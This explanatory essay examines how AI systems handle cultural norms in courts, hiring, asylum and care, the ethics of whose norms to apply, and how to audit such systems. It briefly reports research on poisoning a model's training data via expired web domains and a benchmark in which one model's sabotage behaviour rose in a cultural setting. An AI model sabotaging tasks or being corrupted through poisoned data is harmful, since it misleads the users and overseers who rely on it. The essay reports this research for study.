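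The best-known dispute about risk scores concerned COMPAS, a tool used in American courts. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. COMPAS's defenders could point out that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

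Both statements can be true. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and s the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged. The share of people wrongly flagged, among those not rearrested, is then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

If 60% of the people a tool flags in each of two groups are rearrested, its flags are equally reliable for both. Suppose the tool also flags 60% of the people who are rearrested in each group. If half of one group is rearrested and 30% of the other, the tool wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who are not rearrested, and 17% in the second. Heavier policing of the first group would be enough to produce that difference.

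Narayanan thinks the argument over unequal error rates has drawn attention away from a more basic one about whether to detain people before trial because of what they might do. Such detention doesn't punish a past act, and some philosophers object that it fails to treat people as responsible for their choices. That objection would apply even if COMPAS had identical error rates for everyone. Narayanan considers this debate worth having but doesn't take a side. However, judges predicted danger long before they had software, and a judge's hunch is much harder to check than a score.

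### Judging a person by dialect

Risk tools use a short list of facts, whereas a language model can process a defendant's own words, such as a letter of apology. The defendant's dialect may then affect the model's output, as well as the apology itself.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant unrelated to any crime, the models convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of Standard American English. When the choice was between life in prison and the death penalty, they chose death for 28% and 23%,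 respectively. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

A newer study, by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University, found that models still associate dialects with stereotypes. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that they wrote 260 sets of sentences, with each set expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers measured how strongly each model linked the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady", and collected more than half a million scores.

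The two Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race from those of prestige, which is hard to do with only the two American ones. If a model marks down Nigerian Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, it is probably reacting to the dialect's low status. If it marks down both, race or nationality is a more likely explanation.

Orji argues that any difference in the scores must come from the dialect, since the meaning is the same. That is nearly right, but sentences in different dialects can also differ in how formal they sound, and a casual message to a landlord might lower anyone's score. The study also tested housing decisions, not legal ones, and left out commercial models. Still, a court has even less excuse than a landlord for caring about formality, because a defendant who apologises in her home dialect may well be more sincere than one whose lawyer edited her apology.

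### GPT-4o hears a war crimes appeal

Language models can also be asked to decide a whole case. For *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant had no legal bearing on the outcome, so if the law alone decided the appeal, only whether the lower court followed precedent should have made a difference.

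GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the federal judges did the opposite. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

One reading is that GPT-4o applied the law more faithfully. Courts promise to treat like cases alike, and a war criminal should not go free because he seems likeable. This reading is quite persuasive for defendants from unfamiliar cultures, since judges may sympathise more easily with people whose manners they share.

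On the other reading, the judges knew something that the model and the students did not. Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges. An experienced judge's sympathy may be a sign that a precedent fits the case badly, even if the judge cannot yet explain why. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a column attributing the result to either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom", and perhaps both.

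The experiment cannot settle this, partly because only about eight of its 31 judges saw each of the four versions. It also tested only whether GPT-4o could ignore facts that the law treats as irrelevant. In Canadian sentencing, an Indigenous defendant's childhood is relevant by law, so a model that follows the law closely ought to consider it. But the model might do so poorly, for example by mentioning the childhood and then passing the usual sentence. To test this, researchers could vary the defendant's history, keep the law the same and compare the model's sentences with those of judges who know the community.

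Posner and Saran's later *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated another experiment, in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Some versions of the case gave a fixed rule and others a more flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This is strong evidence that newer models can apply legal doctrine, including some standards. But the researchers could score the answers only because the case had a correct one. They couldn't score answers this way in a case that the standard leaves open, as Hart thought general standards sometimes do.

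According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner doubts that AI models will replace judges soon, although the models already influence legal decisions.

### How harshly would other people react?

Many legal decisions depend on how people respond to bad behaviour. A court may have to decide whether an insult would provoke an ordinary person, or whether a punishment matches the community's sense of how serious an offence is. Results from NormReact, a dataset of everyday norm violations built by Rai and colleagues, suggest that models would be unreliable on such questions, because they predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did.

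The models also predicted a narrower range of feelings for observers. When a relative or close friend did something wrong, shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected observers to feel, but only 4 to 11% of those in the models' answers. A mother whose son has stolen money from a neighbour may be ashamed and want to repay it, but a model is more likely to predict only that she will condemn him. A court that asked the model whether his family would help to put things right could get too pessimistic an answer.

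Both people and models rated observers as more likely to act when emotions were stronger. People's ratings rose gradually, but several models treated even moderate anger as almost certain to lead to some kind of punishment.

Models with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes. When predicting whether strangers would react with emotions such as anger or contempt, Llama identified 96% of the cases in which people expected such a reaction, but only 69% of its positive predictions were correct. Claude identified 73% of these cases, and 80% of its positive predictions were correct. If a court used these models, Llama would report more outrage that did not exist, and Claude would miss more real outrage.

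The study compared the models with what people expect, not with observed reactions. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will respond, so the models may be even further from actual reactions than the comparison suggests. All the scenarios and raters came from the United States, and some scenarios had only three raters. The cause of the gap between the models and people is also unknown. The researchers suggest that training text contains more outrage than everyday restraint, and that later training rewards clear condemnation, but they tested neither idea.

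### What would a reasonable person do?

In many legal systems, people are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. Models might seem well suited to this standard because they estimate Americans' average views of everyday behaviour better than most Americans do.

At a Harvard panel, one speaker argued that models cannot substitute even for an ordinary reader of a legal text, because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She cited research, reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, showing that someone could plant false information in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. Such tampering is a serious worry when a party to a lawsuit has money at stake. Her argument is weaker as a general objection, because the models' accuracy on American norms shows that their answers are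 far from arbitrary.

A harder problem is that the reasonable person standard depends on what people should do, which can differ from what most people do. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these tugs responsible because a whole industry can be careless. A model that predicted what most tug owners did would have got the case wrong. A model that predicted what most people would approve of might have done better, but a court can also decide that most people are mistaken.

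The phrase "in the same circumstances" allows courts to consider culture, and they have to decide how much weight to give it. If the mother who relied on the aunt next door is accused of negligence, the court could compare her with a reasonable parent anywhere in the country, or with a reasonable parent in a community where relatives share the care of children. A model can estimate how each group would judge her, with more confidence for parents nationwide than for the community, but it has no special authority on which comparison is fair.

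Juries deal with some of this disagreement by including people who hold different norms. Suppose 30% of a town considers an aunt next door adequate supervision. A jury of 12 chosen at random from the town would have only a 1.4% chance (0.7¹²) of including none of them. Somebody on the jury could nearly always explain the arrangement to the others, even if they then outvoted her. A model that gives the majority's answer would leave out that explanation unless somebody asked for it. The jury's advantage is smaller in practice because real juries are not random samples, and the people missing from them are often from minorities.

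### Believing an asylum seeker

People who flee persecution can seldom bring documents to prove it, so their claims often depend on whether an official believes them. US law lets judges consider an applicant's demeanour, how plausible the story is and any inconsistency in it, even one unrelated to the main claim. A judge from a different culture than the applicant can misread all three.

Demeanour raises the same problem here as in job interviews, with much more at stake. A woman who looks down and answers briefly may be showing respect to an official, or may be reluctant to describe a rape to a stranger. A system that scored her demeanour would need to identify which norms she was following, and she may have left her country because she rejected some of its norms.

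A thorough check for inconsistencies could do more harm than a careless one, even though this looks like a safer job for a machine. Suppose an honest applicant gives the same 50 details in two interviews with different interpreters, and each detail has a 3% chance of coming out differently because of a memory or translation error. The chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. If an unfamiliar accent raises the error rate to 5%, it becomes 92%. Dates are a common source of mismatches. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, so an interpreter who forgets to convert a year can make a true story look impossible. A tired official might overlook most of these mismatches, but software would list them all. The list is useful if the applicant gets a chance to explain the mismatches, but an official who simply counts them could reject an honest applicant.

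Judging plausibility requires knowing how people behave in another society. A woman might say that her brothers will kill her for refusing a marriage, and the judge has to decide whether that is likely in her village. Models underestimate how much societies differ and often misjudge which are stricter, so a model could dismiss her fear. The tendency that Rai and colleagues found could instead lead it to expect too much punishment, though their study covered only American norms. A model's confident answer about her village is therefore poor evidence either way, and recent reports from people who know the area would be much better.

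Mistakes in these cases are also unusually hard to discover. If a court wrongly refuses an applicant, she may be unable to report what happened after her return, while an applicant who is wrongly accepted has good reason to keep quiet. A system trained on past decisions would learn from thousands of verdicts that nobody had been able to correct.

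## Whose norms should a system apply, and when should it refuse?

Even if developers fixed every error described so far, and a care robot could predict exactly what people in its country preferred, it would still have to choose whether to help a chief executive or a homeless patient first when both needed rehabilitation. In the crash survey that Ng and Kasneci used as their benchmark, respondents on balance favoured people of higher status. A robot that followed the majority would help the chief executive first, and better data about the majority would only make it do so more reliably. DeepSeek's model did badly on the American version of this choice by the study's standard because it hardly ever picked the higher-status person, but many nurses would think it had done well.

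### Why a measurement is not yet a reason

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Most people favour the chief executive" implies "the robot should help the chief executive first" only if we add a premise such as "robots ought to do what most people favour". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects a premise of this kind because people regularly behave in ways that machines ought not to imitate. More data cannot supply the premise. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, a person's choice may reflect a deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misreading of the question.

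*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives more specific reasons to distrust preferences. Some people want things that harm them. Others want to control how their neighbours live, or wish them ill. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to expect little, as the economist Amartya Sen argued. A homeless patient who is used to waiting might say in a survey that he doesn't mind, and a robot that relied on his answer would be treating his past waits as a reason to make him wait again.

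One option is to keep only the strongest preferences. The crash survey's researchers suggested that three of these could be building blocks for a universal machine ethics: sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives and sparing the young. Their list leaves out status, but *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* notes that in the survey's southern group of countries, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young. A German government commission on self-driving cars ruled out any distinction by personal features, including age, in unavoidable crashes, and so rejected the preference for sparing the young as well.

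Measuring what people expect still matters, because their expectations are sometimes most of the reason to do something. If people in a town consider it rude to interrupt an elder, it is rude for a robot to do so there. But the homeless patient needs rehabilitation regardless of what anyone expects. For each norm, a developer has to explain why people's approval should count, and there are several competing explanations.

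### Let the community decide

Moral relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the culture or outlook of the people who make it. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), the main motive for this view is a kind of modesty about faulting people for verdicts we would probably have reached ourselves had we grown up among them. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a society is just when it distributes goods according to its members' shared understanding of what those goods mean. In his view, an outsider who overrides that understanding fails to respect the people who live by it.

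The argument is stronger for AI than for most technologies, because a few companies supply models to much of the world and those models tend to default to roughly American norms. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) treats protection from pressure to assimilate as part of human rights. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) proposes that systems learn a community's values by observing its members rather than follow a universal code written in advance.

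Walzer's version might not help the chief executive. He argued that where people understand medical care as a response to illness, they should distribute it by need. People's preferences about car crashes are poor evidence of what they think medicine is for.

Relativism offers no way to settle a conflict between two moral systems, and it doesn't imply tolerance, since a society's own norms may require it to interfere with its neighbours. The argument from self-determination avoids both problems. A community, like an adult, can have the right to make a decision even if it decides badly. But somebody has to speak for the community, and Gabriel denies that merely governing a territory gives someone the right to determine how AI is used there.

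### The same rights everywhere

Defenders of universal rights reply that some protections should not depend on where a person lives. Gabriel notes that people support human rights for different reasons, and finds justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A developer who relies on these rights can therefore claim not to be imposing one culture's philosophy. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) regards respect for rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. It answers the charge of cultural imperialism with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's suggestion to ask how human rights are universal and how they are relative.

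*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to system design. A universal threshold excludes some positions, and the system can follow cultural or institutional priorities among those that meet it. A care robot built this way could greet patients differently in Osaka and Guadalajara, but could not rank them by wealth in either city.

It is unclear how much a threshold of basic rights can settle. According to Gabriel, rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that as more people are included, they share almost no values except very abstract ones. If each person independently has a 95% chance of accepting a principle, the chance that 100 people all accept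 it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Defenders of rights don't need unanimity, so this doesn't defeat their position. Abstraction is a more serious problem, because a doctor who insists on telling a patient the truth and the patient's daughter, who wants to spare her from it, can both appeal to dignity.

### Principles that opponents can accept

Another approach is to look for principles that people could agree on while still disagreeing about values. Gabriel adapts the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society.

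Suppose two patients could share two rehabilitation sessions. A patient's first session restores 10 points of mobility and a second restores another 4. If the status rule gives both sessions to the chief executive, one patient gains 14 points and the other gains nothing, so someone with an even chance of being either would expect 7. If each patient gets one session, each gains 10, so even a chooser who cares only about averages would reject the status rule. If a second session also restored 10 points, that chooser would be indifferent between the two rules, but Rawls's choosers would still reject the status rule because they guard against ending up in the worst position.

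Reaching real agreement takes a lot of time and resources. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that systems approximate what people would agree to in a fair discussion, using different principles in different domains. The approximation could be wrong, and people are less bound by a hypothetical agreement than by one they have actually made. People could actually endorse the norms by voting, but someone would first have to decide who gets to vote.

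The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourced judgements, preference tuning and written principles for models. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these existing methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* summarises their argument.

### What the role requires

A nurse does not need a theory of justice to know that a patient should not get special treatment for being a chief executive. Physicians who take the World Medical Association's pledge promise not to let a patient's social standing affect their duty, and US federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that a system should also meet the standards of its task or role, rather than simply satisfy anyone's preferences. They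 think preference tuning already partly does this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, admits uncertainty about them and refuses to harm other people.

Mussgnug also argues that a developer who invents new ethics for a medical chatbot risks discarding what doctors learned from terrible failures. Professions developed many of their norms in response to such failures. The Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, for example, followed abuses in German concentration camps.

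But roles vary between countries, as the conflicting stroke guidelines show, and professions have also defended bad norms. An AI system also answers to different people than a nurse does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that a system playing a social role mediates a relationship between the user and the company behind it. The ideal of a good assistant gives less guidance when several people have competing claims. A 2025 paper listed on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page similarly criticizes the common aim of building models that are helpful, honest and harmless.

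### Caste and gender in hiring

Suppose an Indian employer trains a hiring tool on its past choices, and the tool learns to prefer surnames common among higher castes. The tool should refuse to use caste, even though many local managers share the preference. A rights-based threshold rules out the preference, an applicant who did not know her caste would not agree to it, and a recruiter's role is to find someone who can do the work. The argument for following the community's norms also fails here, because the rejected applicants belong to the community too and India's constitution prohibits caste discrimination by the state.

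Expectations about gender are harder to separate from manners. Suppose people in a region expect women to be more modest than men. A tool that takes this into account can recognise that a woman who plays down her work may have done it well. But if the tool copies local interviewers, it will also mark down a woman for openly claiming credit, when it would reward a man for the same answer. Better cultural knowledge would then produce sex discrimination. To avoid this, the tool should use the norm to interpret what applicants mean, but not mark down those who break it.

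Other people's expectations sometimes affect how well someone can do a job. A door-to-door sales firm might find that its customers buy less from women, so a tool built only to predict sales would reject women. A women's refuge might want female counsellors because its residents are afraid of men. Role norms alone do not clearly distinguish these cases, since the applicant's sex affects job performance in both. The test of what people could accept distinguishes them better, because a male counsellor can see why a frightened resident's need should outweigh his interest in one job, but a saleswoman has no comparable reason to give way to customers who dislike dealing with women.

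### A diagnosis the family wants to keep quiet

A daughter asks a hospital's AI assistant not to tell her mother, a patient there, that she has cancer. In their country, doctors often tell relatives first. The daughter can appeal to this custom, and she may be right that her mother would want it followed.

Universal rights do not require anyone to tell the mother the truth against her wishes. The European convention on biomedicine gives patients a right to know what doctors have learned about their health, and also requires respect for a wish not to know. On this view, the mother can let her daughter receive the news, but the daughter cannot make that choice for her. Someone who believes the family should decide will object that this already treats the mother as a separate individual. A hospital can often avoid this disagreement by asking every patient on admission how much they want to know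 and who should hear results first. If it asks only after the bad result arrives, the question itself may reveal what the daughter wanted to hide.

If nobody asked in time, refusing to answer is not neutral, because an assistant that has discussed every earlier test with the mother and suddenly declines to discuss this one has more or less told her that the diagnosis is serious. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that designing an AI system unavoidably involves a moral choice where values fundamentally conflict. The most defensible design would keep the assistant from announcing a serious diagnosis to any patient, and would have it pass the mother's questions to a doctor without lying to her. That leaves the hard decision to the doctor, who can speak to both women and take responsibility for the result.

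### A minority within a minority

Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man. A 1939 rule barred their children from membership in the Pueblo but allowed it for the children of men who married outside the Pueblo. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim of sex discrimination, and it gave weight to the Pueblo's right to govern itself.

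If the Pueblo had used software to check membership applications and the vendor had built in equal treatment, a company would have overruled a people whose decisions outsiders had often overruled before. Officials defended Canada's residential schools as good for Indigenous children, so a more powerful society's claim to be acting on universal values deserves suspicion. But the philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that special rights for groups can strengthen men's control over the women in them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect the majority's values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. It also notes that a single moderate answer can hide that people's judgements form several incompatible clusters.

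Role norms do not help much with the membership rule, because a clerk's job is to apply it. The Pueblo's members would probably reject the rule if they chose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, because none of them would know whether they were a man or a woman. But the Pueblo could reply that it never agreed to settle its membership that way.

The case for deferring to a community is much weaker when its software withholds information. Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist who defends leaving groups alone, argues that their authority depends on members' freedom to leave. A woman cannot easily use that freedom if the community's assistant won't tell her where to find a refuge. The assistant could decline to criticise the community's marriage customs, but it should answer a member who asks how to leave.

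### Culture assigned by name

A system that follows a community's norms must first determine who belongs to that community, and many systems guess from a country or a name. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models focused on identity and heritage when portraying people from non-white groups, and associated Middle Eastern people with religion. Indicating a group by surname instead of a label showed promise in reducing such stereotypes, though models sometimes misread the surnames. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) found that replacing stated nationalities with names typical of those countries reduced stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them.

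Names alone can change a model's judgement of someone's character. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained Black names, but the average gap was tiny (0.012) and statistically significant in only one model. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than otherwise identical people with white names, the reverse of the usual finding in experiments with human employers. The study suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid this widely tested form of discrimination. An employer who tested a model only for hiring discrimination could miss stereotypes in its other judgements.

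Accurate statistics would not solve the problem, because some patients reject the customs of the country they come from. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, add that general surveys may not capture the values people want in a particular AI system. A woman who defers to her father at dinner may still want blunt advice from a chatbot. Bravansky et al. recommend asking people which of their values matter for the system in question.

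### When a verdict changes the norm

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the developers of Delphi, argues that a model that issues moral judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms, even if its developers only meant to describe them.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) showed 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helped or refused to help another, who already had a good or bad reputation. The models had to decide whether the first person now deserved a good reputation. Nearly all agreed that it is good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations.

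The researchers then simulated a population in which people copied the most successful behaviour and everyone judged others by the same norm. The table compares four such norms when everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

| Norm | Helping a person with a bad reputation | Refusing to help that person | Interactions that end in help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | about 96% |
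| Simple standing | Good | Good | about 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | about 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, the norm that produced the most cooperation when people shared opinions but almost none when they formed their own. Under stern judging, if two observers disagree about whether a recipient is good, they also disagree about whoever helps that recipient, and the disagreement spreads. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so it sustained more cooperation when people formed their own opinions.

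When Pires and colleagues instructed several models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring, a norm that achieves only about half as much cooperation as stern judging when people share opinions.

The simulation assumes that everyone adopts one model's verdicts and that the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. The models were fairly old and included GPT-4o and Grok 2. The simulation shows that small differences between models could matter, but not that they have changed any real society. High cooperation is also not a complete moral goal, since stern judging reaches 96% cooperation partly by making it wrong to help anyone with a bad reputation.

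*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people adopt a model's moral verdicts. It presented 165 people in Russia with 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants heard six actors on a video call give the same scripted answer. Others heard scripted answers from a supposed AI, which gave one group a sentence or two of reasoning as well. A control group answered alone. On a measure where lower scores meant more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant.

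People who had heard the actors often conformed only in public. About 56% of their spoken answers differed from what they wrote privately, compared with 2.6% among people who had heard the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the reasons changed what people actually thought. But participants wrote their answers moments after speaking, so the experiment does not show that any change lasted. The paper is also inconsistent about which way the scripted answers leaned, and it measures conformity by how close answers were to ones derived from the control group, who had heard no advice. The result needs replication with a clearer measure.

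A developer cannot escape this influence by making a system's norms permanent. Wynn and colleagues object that preference tuning and written principles aim at a fixed target while societies keep changing. Gabriel warns against tying AI closely to present morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices without recognising them.

### Where the positions agree and divide

None of the positions supports ranking patients by status just because survey respondents favoured high-status people in crashes. Walzer would consider how the community understands medicine. Under the other positions, the decision would depend on rights, on terms the homeless patient could accept, or on a nurse's duties. All of them leave room for local manners, but none gives a system a good reason to guess a patient's wishes from her surname when it could ask her.

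People who put self-determination first and people who defend universal rights disagree when a community has considered a norm carefully and still wants it. Suppose a town holds an open debate that includes its homeless residents, then votes to give its major employers priority for rehabilitation. Someone who puts self-determination first could tell the robot to comply. A defender of universal rights would want it to refuse, but would then have to explain why a foreign software company should have the power to enforce that refusal.

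They also disagree about how much a person's own acceptance should count. Suppose a widow who has always deferred to her sons tells the hospital's assistant to give them her results and do whatever they decide. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant respects her values. Someone persuaded by Sen's point about lowered expectations would want to know whether she ever had another choice. But an assistant that asked her this only because of where she was born would be treating her culture as a reason to doubt her word.

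## How can these failures be found?

Developers often report a single accuracy figure for a system, and that figure can be high even if the system fails most people who follow a minority norm. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases. The majority's norm applies in 800 of them, and the system's decision matches it in 95% of those, or 760. A minority's norm applies in the other 200, and the system's decision matches it in 40% of those, or 80. The system is correct in 840 of the 1,000 cases, so the developer reports 84% accuracy.

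An update could make the system worse for the minority while overall accuracy improves. If an update raises agreement on the majority's 800 cases from 95% to 99% but lowers agreement on the minority's 200 cases from 40% to 30%, the system gains 32 correct answers and loses 20, so overall accuracy rises from 84% to 85.2%.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group would expose the problem, but only if the labels come from people who know the minority's norm. If majority annotators labelled all 1,000 cases by their own norm, and the system made its 120 minority errors by applying that same norm, the labels would match the system's mistakes. If the two norms agreed on the other 80 minority cases, measured accuracy would be 100% for the minority and 96% overall.

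Real gaps can be smaller, but an average can still hide them. For example, GPT-5's average correlation with people's ratings within a society was 0.86, but it was 0.89 in the West and 0.78 in Africa. Eriksson and colleagues could see this difference only because they had surveyed people in each society.

### Changing one cue, or a whole manner

In a substitution test, an auditor changes one cue, such as a name or an accent, and keeps everything else fixed. If the score changes more than it does between identical runs, the cue caused the change. The auditor doesn't need to know the right score, because two answers that differ only in that cue should get the same score.

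Testing one feature at a time can miss a penalty for a whole style of speaking. Changing names had no lasting effect on the scores of Indian interviews, yet those interviews still scored lower than British ones. A modest applicant may say "we", mention luck, put the result last and leave out her own title. If each habit lowers her score by 1.5 points and the auditor can only detect effects of three points or more, the auditor will find nothing in four separate tests, even though the habits together lower her score by six points.

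An auditor can instead change the whole style at once. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. They then had five models choose between paired letters, using 600 pairs in all. The strength of the preference between individualist and collectivist letters varied significantly with whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An employer's audit should therefore use the employer's exact prompt.

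Rewriting a letter also makes it harder to keep everything else fixed. A modest version may leave out an achievement, and a lower score would then partly reflect the missing information. GPT-4o's version of a collectivist letter may also be a caricature. Applicants who share the style could check whether the letters sound like something they would write.

Auditors can also change the setting of a test. *CuBEs* (2026) compared ordinary tests of model behaviour with versions set in a cultural context. Kimi K2's score for sabotage rose from 4.67 to 8.31, but many of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour showed no clear change. A result from one setting may not hold in another.

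### Comparing models with surveys

Survey comparisons are easy to run because the human answers already exist and a developer only has to put the same questions to a model. But the results can depend heavily on how the developer asks. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, and separately asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two auditors could therefore match the same model to different countries because they listed the options in a different order.

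A neutral option can matter even more. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference" to the scale, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They argue that the apparent ranking came from the format of the test. But a hiring tool that has to put one of two applicants first has no neutral option, so a forced choice may be the more realistic test for that use.

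Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. On average, the distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. With an optimised prompt, the ratio fell to 1.94. Averaging may explain part of this gap, because a country's average smooths out individual differences. Even a real citizen's answers would probably be further from their country's average than another country's average is.

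The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some findings about newer models look more robust. For example, the compression that Eriksson and colleagues found persisted when the wording and scale changed. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering hypotheses in advance, as Eriksson and colleagues did, so that researchers cannot choose the format that gives the most striking result.

Stable answers can still be uninformative. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of nearly every scale. Such a model looks accurate for any country whose true score is near the middle. Comparing the model's ranking of countries with their true ranking, as Ng and Kasneci did with Kendall's tau, avoids this mistake. But a survey comparison tests the opinions a model states, which may differ from how it scores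 an applicant.

### Test sets built on communities' norms

Some test sets use norms that members of a community have described. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with communities around the world. GPT-4 turned these etiquette norms into about 2,600 short stories covering 75 countries. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party, and the model being tested must judge whether this was acceptable. In Egypt the right answer is no, because leaving a little food signifies abundance and shows appreciation. The communities supplied the norms but did not write the stories, and the paid workers who checked a sample lived in the United States, Mexico and India.

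Models see each story with the specific rule, with a general value and the country, or with the country alone. In 2024 the best models scored below 82% even with the rule. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested newer ones:

| Model | Given the rule | Given a value and the country | Given only the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
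| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |

The last column makes the models look much worse than they are. About 30% of the stories are labeled "neutral" because the rule paired with the story does not apply to it. In a published example, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the paired rule is about complimenting food in Mexico. A model given only "Mexico" is not shown that rule, so it may sensibly answer that sharing lunch is acceptable, which the test counts as wrong. Gemini got none of the neutral stories right when it was given only the country. The other stories make up 69.5% of the test, so its overall score of 65.3% means it got about 94% of them right.

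Singh and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can identify that a norm applies and whether it can identify that someone has followed it. The distinction matters for the modest applicant, whose "we" is courteous in an interview but unhelpful in court. The two newer models in the table kept these judgements separate when given the rule or the general value. Five small open-weight models did not, even when given the rule. If the character had broken it, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to classify it as not applying.

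People wrote the questions in CulturalBench, and five others checked each one. The benchmark grew out of one-hour workshops, described in *CulturalTeaming* (2024), in which 45 people tried to write questions that would expose gaps in models' cultural knowledge. A later version has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored between 79% and 81% on CulturalBench in *x1* (2026). CulturalBench has an easy and a hard format for the same questions, and GPT-4o's scores on the two differed by 27 points, so interpreting a score depends on knowing which format was used.

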